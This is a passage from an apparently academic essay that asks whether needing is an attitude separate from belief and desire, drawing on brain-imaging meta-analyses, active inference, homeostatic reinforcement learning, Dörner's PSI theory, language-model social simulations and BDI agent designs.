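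### Hungry people in brain scanners

Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues (2022), in *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value*, looked for a difference between needing and wanting in people. They treated "wanting" as the brain's reaction to a cue that predicts a reward and prompts the person to seek it, and "needing" as its reaction to something the person has been deprived of, whether or not she seeks it. They combined the locations of brain activity from many experiments and tested where these locations coincided more than chance would predict.

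| | Wanting | Needing |
|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Responded to cues for a reward, mostly money or points | Saw, smelled or tasted food while hungry, usually after fasting for 4 to 24 hours |
| Experiments | 34 | 38 |
| Participants | 3,306 | 733 |
| Most consistent activity | The ventral tegmental area, striatum and pallidum | The middle insula and, to some extent, the lower rear part of the putamen |

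The ventral tegmental area contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons, and the striatum includes the nucleus accumbens. The insula receives signals about the state of the body. Wanting and needing also shared some activity in the front of the insula and in the caudate nucleus, which helps select actions.

Bosulu and colleagues conclude that needing and wanting both influence what a person chooses, but only wanting gives her the energy to pursue it. She must also want the food she needs before she is fully motivated to get it. They cite older research in which cues for food made animals want to eat, but cues that signalled hunger did not. Wanting can also occur without needing, as when people who have eaten M&Ms until they are full eat more after seeing a cue for them.

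If this is right, needing has its own role, steering choices without driving action. That would be the best support in neuroscience for treating need as more than a strong desire. But people in the wanting experiments could do something to get a reward, while Bosulu and colleagues excluded from the needing group any experiment in which a food cue prompted people to seek food. This difference would help explain why regions involved in energetic action were less consistently active in people who were only looking at pictures of chocolate. Bosulu and colleagues accept that hungry people would also show activity in dopamine regions if a food cue prompted them to act.

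The rewards also differed. The wanting experiments mostly used money or points, while the needing experiments used food. Bosulu and colleagues think the difference in tasks matters more than the difference in rewards, but their data can't separate the two effects.

There is a simpler explanation for the activity in the insula. The insula helps to process taste, and several of the needing experiments compared one taste with another, or with water, in people who were all hungry. Some of the activity may therefore come from tasting. The rest could come from the brain tracking hunger, which seems closer to perceiving the body than to having an attitude towards food.

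"Wanting" in this research means the pull of a cue, which also differs from what BDI means by desire. Bosulu and colleagues say that needing can produce a "cognitive desire", which draws on memories and on expectations about what an action will bring. That is much closer to desire in the BDI sense. So the brain could have separate systems for needing and "wanting" without separating needing from *desiring*. At most, the results support a bodily state that influences desires, with its own brain regions for monitoring that state.

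Bosulu and colleagues also speculate that addiction is closer to wanting, while dependence, in which people try to escape the misery of withdrawal, is closer to needing. This could explain the smoker's case. A nicotine patch might relieve his withdrawal but leave him wanting a cigarette whenever somebody lights one. But both states draw him towards nicotine, so they could be two kinds of desire.

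### Need as a distance from where the body should be

*Needing* (Bosulu, Pezzulo and Hétu, 2024) describes need mathematically, using active inference. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and both revises those predictions and acts to make them come true. A creature that predicts being well fed will therefore look for food when it isn't. The theory measures the mismatch by "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature's model assigns to what it senses. For example, if the model assigns being fed a probability of 0.9, surprise is about 0.1 when the creature is fed and about 2.3 when it isn't.

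Bosulu, Pezzulo and Hétu describe a need as "pervasive surprise", a measure of how far the organism is from the state it prefers. The hungry driver's surprise, in this sense, stays high while she goes without food, even though nothing has startled her. On their account, needing is the process of trying to reduce this surprise.

In their simulations, greater need made an agent more inclined to occupy its preferred states, whether or not it predicted an external reward. Need also increased the "precision" of stimuli and actions that led to those states, which is roughly the agent's confidence in them. A path to food would then influence a hungry agent more than a full one. Bosulu, Pezzulo and Hétu suggest that needs amplify the value of rewards and their cues in this way, which fits what happened to the salt lever.

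The finding that need can motivate an agent without any predicted reward is weak evidence for a separate attitude, because it follows largely from how need is defined. If need is the distance from a preferred state and the agent acts to reduce that distance, a greater need will motivate it more strongly even when nothing signals a reward. The simulations show that the idea is coherent and can reproduce some known effects of need, but they don't show that brains work this way.

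The preferred states also look very much like desires. They specify what the agent will try to bring about, and how strongly it prefers them affects how hard it tries. The model shows how need could operate independently of reward *prediction*, but this doesn't make need independent of desire. The most natural interpretation is that the model describes a bodily state that strengthens some desires.

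*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* separates the need from the goal more clearly. On its account, the current need is given by signals from inside the body that show how far something such as glucose is from its best level. Separate predictions specify the goal, which is what the animal has to bring about by acting, such as having food in its mouth. The need is therefore information about the body, and the goal has the role of a selected desire in BDI.

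In *Needing*, the distance from a preferred state also does the motivating, but an animal's deficit and its motivation may be different quantities. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* defines the food deficit at a given time by the gap between the body's set point and its current state:

> D = f(|h* − h|)

Here h* is the set point and h is the current state. Theories of homeostatic reinforcement learning similarly define drive as a distance from a set point. Animals can also forecast changes in the deficit, and adding these to the current deficit gives a predicted deficit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the driver has a deficit of 6 units and sees a meal that will remove 4. Her predicted deficit is 2, although she hasn't eaten yet.

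The framework treats motivation as need that has built up over time. In a simulation, this accumulated need drove behaviour, and the researchers compared the need model and the motivation model with recordings of neural activity. If the distinction is correct, an animal could have a large deficit before it had much motivation to eat. That is a good reason to distinguish needing from being motivated, but it counts against treating the need as an attitude, because a gap between a set point and a current level is no more a mental state than the gap between a thermostat's setting and the temperature of the room.

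Recent work on active inference could shorten the list of attitudes. Critics have complained that the theory leaves no proper place for desire because the agents it describes have only beliefs. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) replies that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as an inference that runs from changes in the agent's feelings down to how much confidence to place in particular courses of action. If desire is a kind of inference, it is hard to see why need would be a basic attitude. But this is a theoretical proposal, and someone who accepts it could still distinguish the part of the process that registers a lack from the part that settles what to do.

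### Two things that psychologists call needs

Psychologists also use the word "need", in two senses, for things other than food and salt. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, a psychological need is a requirement for wellbeing. The theory lists three: autonomy, a sense of acting willingly; competence, a sense of being effective; and relatedness, a sense of being close to other people. Doyal and Gough use "autonomy" slightly differently, to mean the ability to make informed choices.

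Deci and Ryan hold that everyone does worse without these experiences, including people who say they don't value them. On their theory, a psychological need, like Paul's need for iron, doesn't depend on the person's attitudes. The theory therefore doesn't support the view that needing is a separate attitude.

An older tradition, which owes much to Henry Murray's work in the 1930s, uses "need" for a motive that is stronger in some people than in others. David McClelland studied the needs for achievement, power and affiliation, and estimated their strength from stories people made up about pictures. Someone with a high need for achievement looks for difficult tasks and enjoys doing them well. Having a low need for achievement doesn't mean that a person is deprived of anything. In this sense, a need is a lasting tendency to want certain things, and so a kind of desire.

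A person can have a need in one sense but barely have it in the other. A man who takes little interest in other people's company may score low on McClelland's measure of the need for affiliation. If Deci and Ryan are right, he will still suffer if he lacks close relationships, because he requires relatedness as much as anyone else.

Kennon Sheldon tried to join the two senses in a two-process model published in 2011. He argued that lacking an experience they require tends to make people look for it. When they find it, the experience improves their wellbeing and rewards whatever they did to get it. A requirement can therefore also be a motive, at least when people notice that something is missing.

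Sheldon and two colleagues tested the idea on Facebook users. People who used the site more felt more connected to others but also more disconnected, which would make sense if feeling disconnected leads people to use the site and using it makes them feel connected. The researchers then asked people to stay off Facebook for 48 hours. Those who came to feel more disconnected during that time used it more over the next two days, but changes in how connected people felt did not affect their later use.

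Feeling disconnected had an effect that merely feeling less connected did not. This is some evidence that people respond differently to lacking something than to losing something pleasant. But feeling disconnected is not the same as needing company. The ambitious man may need company without feeling cut off, while someone with plenty of close friends may feel that way for an evening. An unpleasant feeling and a desire for contact probably sent people back to Facebook. Sheldon's model therefore fits the view that unmet needs shape desires, as a shortage of sodium did in the rats, and it doesn't require an attitude of needing between the unmet need and the desire.

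## Do artificial agents that have needs require a separate attitude for them?

Anyone who builds an artificial agent can inspect its program, whereas researchers have to infer what goes on inside a rat that is short of salt. The agent's need might be an entry with its own content, stored alongside the agent's beliefs and desires. It might be a number that rises until the program produces a goal. Or the program might contain nothing that corresponds to the need, and only the designer thinks of the agent as needing anything.

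### A robot that needs oil

Aaron Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz, in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005), treat a need as whatever a system requires to function. Animals and machines can both have needs in this sense. The system may have a separate internal state that represents the need, but it doesn't have to.

Suppose a delivery robot has a low battery and dry wheels. When its voltage sensor reads below a threshold, its program sends it to the charger. It has no sensor for oil. The robot needs both electricity and oil, but only its need for electricity has a counterpart in the program. If the wheels seize, an engineer will blame the lack of oil, even though nothing in the robot registered it. Before his blood test, Paul's need for iron was like the robot's need for oil.

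Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz sort internal states by their function. A state is desire-like if its function is to get the system to bring something about or preserve it, and belief-like if its function is to supply information that desire-like states can use. The robot's voltage reading is belief-like, and the state that sends the robot to the charger is desire-like. A program that has both does not seem to require a separate state of need.

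A simpler robot might have a single switch that closes when the charge is low and sends the robot to the charger. Someone could call the closed switch a state of need, since it both registers a lack and triggers a response. But a designer who wants the robot to finish a delivery first, or to choose between two chargers, has to separate the information that the charge is low from the decision about what to do.

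*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes agents whose needs don't appear among their instructions. Each agent is a language model in a simulated world where standing still uses one unit of energy, moving uses two and producing offspring uses 150. The designers didn't give the agents the goal of surviving. Because of the world's rules, an agent still needs energy to keep moving, even if it never forms the goal of getting some or mentions energy in its reasoning. Readers can check whether an agent mentions energy, because the researchers recorded the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions.

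### From an empty tank to a goal

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave needs a larger role in the program. His PSI theory describes how motivation, emotion and thought work together, and Joscha Bach later developed it into a computer architecture called MicroPsi. Dörner pictures each need as a tank that should stay at a certain level, called the set point. Some tanks are for bodily needs, such as energy and water. Others are for company, certainty about what will happen, and competence at dealing with it.

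A falling level leads to a goal in several steps:

1. The level drops below its set point. The size of the gap is the size of the need.
2. The gap produces an urge, a signal that grows stronger as the gap widens.
3. The urge calls up memories of situations that reduced it before, and one of these becomes a possible goal. The urge and the goal together form a motive.
4. Motives compete. The strength of each depends on how strong the urge is and how likely the agent is to succeed. The motive already in charge gets a small bonus, so that the agent doesn't keep changing its mind.
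5. The agent plans how to reach the winning motive's goal.

Suppose an agent has an urge of 0.6 for water and 0.4 for energy. It estimates a 50% chance of finding water and a 90% chance of finding food. Multiplying each urge by the chance of satisfying it gives 0.30 for water and 0.36 for food, so the agent looks for food, although it needs water more.

In this scheme, the need itself isn't about anything. A low tank doesn't specify a stream or a bottle, and there is content only once memory supplies a goal. The motive is a better candidate for a state of need because it has content and arises from a lack. But the agent gets all its goals this way, including exploring and finding company. It has no separate desires to contrast with its motives, so a programmer could rename every motive a desire without changing what the agent does.

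Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt the theory to agents that act mainly by talking. Their agents have needs for competence, for reducing uncertainty and for good relations with the user, among others. They calculate the urge from each need as follows:

> urge = importance × φ(target level − current level)

Here φ is a function the designer chooses, and it can stay low for small gaps and rise steeply for large ones. If a user asks for a summary of research on memory and sleep, the request is so broad that the agent's need to reduce uncertainty becomes urgent, so the agent asks what the user has in mind before it starts a long search. Mikeda and Goertzel present this as a design and haven't built a complete system.

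They criticise the BDI model because it doesn't explain where desires come from or why their strength changes. The criticism is fair, since the model starts with a list of desires. However, they treat needs as the source of an agent's desires and goals, not as a fourth attitude alongside beliefs, desires and intentions.

### The same food, worth more

PSI agents learn from experience what reduces an urge. A related approach, homeostatic reinforcement learning, formalizes this kind of learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the designer decides what counts as a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead calculate the reward from the state of the agent's body.

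They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as its glucose level and its temperature. For each quantity, hᵢ is the current value and h*ᵢ is the set point. The "drive" combines the gaps between them:

> D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the quantities, and the modeller chooses n and m. If something the agent consumes changes its body by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

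> r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that only energy matters, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the energy deficit. The table shows what one unit of food is worth to three agents that differ only in their energy deficit.

| Deficit before eating | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The most depleted agent gets almost four times as much reward from the food as the second agent. The third is already full, so eating takes it past its set point and counts as a punishment.

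One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If the second agent is short of three units of water as well, its drive is √(2⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.85. Eating reduces this to about 9.06, so the food is worth only 0.8 instead of 3. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of the same effect in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

The extra value of food to a hungry agent depends on the choice of n and m. If both were 1, a unit of food would be worth 1 whether the deficit was 6 or 2. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1, because the model then reproduces several known facts about animals. One formula can therefore cover these facts, but the model doesn't independently predict that food is worth more to a hungry agent.

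Their main mathematical result is that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as it can to the set points over time. The result holds only if the agent gives less weight to later rewards. Otherwise, an agent that nearly starved all week and ate on Sunday would earn the same total as one that ate every day, provided they began and ended the week in the same condition.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define a need as the deviation of an internal state from its set point, and use "drive" only for what links the need to motivation. A need in this sense has no more representational content than the level in one of Dörner's tanks.

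In the model, an animal's estimate of what a food will do for it does have content. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the animal makes this estimate from taste and smell, because it can't wait for digestion to find out the effect. It calculates the reward from the estimate, which can be wrong. They suggest that animals like saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate what it will do for them.

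Keramati and Gutkin also simulate an older experiment on thirsty animals. Some could peck a key that delivered water to the mouth. For others, the key delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group learned to peck, but the second showed no interest in the key, although water quenches thirst by either route. In the model, this happens because the animals can't taste water that goes straight to the stomach, so their estimate of what the key provides stays at zero.

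This result separates what the animal needs from what moves it to act, as a theory of need states should. But the model does this using a measurement of the body and an estimate of what a drink will do. The estimate works like a belief, and the value the agent learns to attach to pecking works like a desire.

The agent can even act on a need it doesn't have yet. When animals repeatedly received alcohol after a signal, they learned to counteract the drop in body temperature that alcohol causes. When the signal later came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same, because warming up in advance reduced their total deviation from normal temperature. They had only learned what tended to follow the signal, and didn't require an attitude towards their future need for warmth.

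### Language models with a hunger variable

Several recent projects give language-model agents explicit needs so that they will behave more like people in simulated cities. Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, update bodily needs such as hunger with a simple rule:

> need now = the smaller of (maximum need) and (previous need + natural increase − amount satisfied)

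For example, if an agent's hunger starts at 6, rises by 1 and then falls by 3 when the agent eats a snack, it ends at 4. Less physical needs, such as safety and belonging, change in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. The language model takes a description of an event, such as an unkind remark in a group, and estimates how much the event changes the need.

When a need becomes active, the agent lists possible actions. The language model scores each one on how much the agent likes it, whether other people would approve and how easy it would be, and the agent does the one that scores highest. The need is therefore a number that triggers the search for a goal, and the language model supplies the goal's content.

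Yan and colleagues tested the agents against records of how 159 people in Beijing moved over seven days. They compared complete agents with agents that lacked the part of the program that handles needs. Across their experiments, removing the parts for motivation, planning or learning multiplied errors by 1.5 to 3.2, and they report that some errors in movement were up to ten times higher without motivation. This is good evidence that need variables make simulated people more realistic, but not evidence for an attitude of need, because neither version of the agent had one.

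A later study, *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026), was less encouraging about the realism of such simulations. It examined two simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim, using data on real movements in Greater Paris and Shanghai. Agents in AgentSociety have changing levels of hunger, energy, safety and social connection. *CitySim* (2025) describes an extension in which the program also calculates how well the agent's needs have been met and includes this figure in the prompt the language model uses to write the agent's long-term goals.

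Santos and colleagues found that the simulators got some broad patterns of activity right but did badly on how far people travel, how long they stay and where they go next. In AgentSociety, this was partly because an agent acting on a need could choose its destination from every place on the map, so a hungry agent might travel to a distant place that had nothing to do with food. The original program didn't record which places agents visited, so nobody could tell from its records whether a trip had served the need behind it.

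The hunger variable had made the agent go out, but the connection between hunger and food had failed. An ordinary goal of eating, together with correct information about which places serve food, would have sent the agent to a restaurant, so the failure does not show that it required a state of need with "eating" as its content. CitySim's code is not public, so Santos and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description and corrected the choice of destinations. This brought the lengths of trips closer to reality, but the agents' movements still differed greatly from those of real people, so the missing connection was only part of the problem.

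A language model can also write "I'm hungry" when no variable in the program corresponds to hunger. Mikeda and Goertzel object to designs that rely on such text. They want a lasting record that designers can inspect and that affects what the agent does. They criticise an earlier system for "desire-driven autonomy" because, they say, its desires come from the text of a prompt and not from a lasting deficit. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) argues that the needs in this kind of system are often reactive, like hunger, and don't capture how people trade off their values. It proposes starting from a psychological theory of basic values instead. Designers could meet these criticisms with better variables and a richer source of goals, without adding a separate attitude of need.

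### Three sellers and one book

Some BDI designers have added needs more directly. Bart Gajderowicz, Mark Fox and Michael Grüninger developed an ontology of social service needs that represents a client, such as a homeless person, as an agent with its own goals. They draw on Maslow's hierarchy to rank these goals, since it holds that people tend to see to food and safety before companionship or self-respect. This helps explain why a client might skip a training course to look for somewhere to sleep. But if needs serve mainly to rank goals, a designer could label each goal with its priority instead of adding a separate attitude.

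Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg set a better precedent for adding an attitude to BDI in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, where they added obligations and norms. For them, an obligation usually comes from a promise or contract with somebody in particular, while a norm is a general rule of a group. They argue that an agent's goals can come from its own desires, its obligations or the norms of its society, and that designers should represent these sources separately.

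Their example is a program that buys a book for its owner, who wants one copy and can spend no more than $50. Because of unlucky timing, the program commits itself to three sellers.

| Seller | Price | Result of not paying | What favours this seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | A $10 cancellation fee, which Amazon may waive | Obligations, because breaking this one carries the heaviest penalty |
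| eBay | $35 | Damage to the owner's public reputation | Norms, because public commitments come first |
| El Cheapo, a book broker | $28 | Some hassle and a private loss of reputation | The desire to pay as little as possible |

If the program stored all this as desires of various strengths, it could still pick a seller, but it would lose the information it needs to choose sensibly. It could ask Amazon to waive the fee only if it had a record that it owed Amazon something and what the penalty was. In the story, the program asks and Amazon agrees. The program then discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, cancels that purchase and buys from El Cheapo without breaking any commitment.

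Separate records also let the designer choose how to settle conflicts. She can build a dutiful agent that puts obligations first, or a hedonistic one that puts desires first. She can also have the agent choose whatever ranks first in at least two of the three sources, although this rule doesn't help with the book, because each source ranks a different seller first. Dignum and colleagues point out that no method of combining separate rankings can have every desirable property, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. They are also wary of putting everything on one scale with fixed weights, because the importance of a motive changes with the situation. For example, ten dollars matters less to someone with a higher income.

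Probably the strongest reason for giving obligations their own category is that they have a different structure from desires. Dignum and colleagues write an obligation with places for the agent who owes it, the agent it is owed to and the organisation that enforces it, while a desire has no such places. Obligations also have stricter consistency rules, because an agent's desires can conflict freely but its obligations to the same person from the same source can't. It can still owe incompatible things to different people.

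Needs could also have their own structure. "A needs X for P" includes a purpose, P, which "A desires X" lacks. The DOLCE definition of need₀ omits the purpose, which is partly why it looks so much like the definition of desire. A designer who modelled needs on obligations would record what each need is for and what will happen if nobody meets it.

But obligations are a doubtful model for a *mental* attitude. The program owes eBay $35 as soon as it wins the auction, even if it hasn't yet read the notification. Dignum and colleagues call obligations sources of motivation, and an agent can have an obligation, like a need, without being aware of it. Their work shows that a BDI design may benefit from a fourth or fifth category, but that category can be a record of the agent's situation rather than a new way of thinking about something.

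### What a designer would gain

A variable is enough to represent a need that the designer can list in advance and measure. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), for instance, describes simulated animals that need energy and company. Each need has a set point between 0 and 1, and the animals act to keep both within a workable range.

Most instrumental needs don't involve a drop in some internal level. The delivery robot might need a key card to enter a building, for example. The designer can't provide a variable for every object the robot might require, so the program has to be able to create entries such as "a key card, for the delivery to the third floor". A hunger variable couldn't represent this. A state of need could, but so could an instrumental goal, which BDI programs can already create.

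A separate category lets the designer give needs their own rules. For example, the robot might drop a desire as soon as it found something it preferred, but keep a need until somebody met it, the delivery was cancelled or the robot learned that the door was open. It might also reject any plan that left a need unmet, and only then compare the rest. If needs only added weight to a plan, enough small advantages could outweigh them, and the robot might run its battery flat to make several quick deliveries.

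A separate record would also let the agent keep track of a need that it has decided not to act on. The man who won't apologise to his sister knows that she will come to the wedding only if he does. A program in his position could record that the apology is needed for her to come, without making it a goal, and return to it if its priorities changed. With only a single number for "need for family", the program could detect that something was wrong but not what would fix it.

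The designer could do all of this without a new attitude. She could label an ordinary goal "necessary for the delivery" and write her rules for goals with that label. She could store the unwanted apology as a belief about what the sister's attendance requires. A separate category might still be more convenient, because other programs could search it and engineers could check it more easily.

A designer can make need a distinct attitude in her own agent. Suppose she builds two robots with the same beliefs, desires and intentions, but gives only one of them an entry for needing to stay charged. If her program rejects plans that conflict with such entries, that robot will reject a long trip that the other accepts. A similar difference between people would support a separate attitude of need in humans. But the robots differ because she wrote the rule, so they don't show that human minds contain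 anything similar.

Researchers could test whether the rule makes an agent better at its job. Yan and colleagues didn't test this, because their experiment compared agents that had need variables with agents that didn't. A more useful experiment would give two groups of agents the same variables and the same ability to form goals, and add separate entries for needs to only one group.
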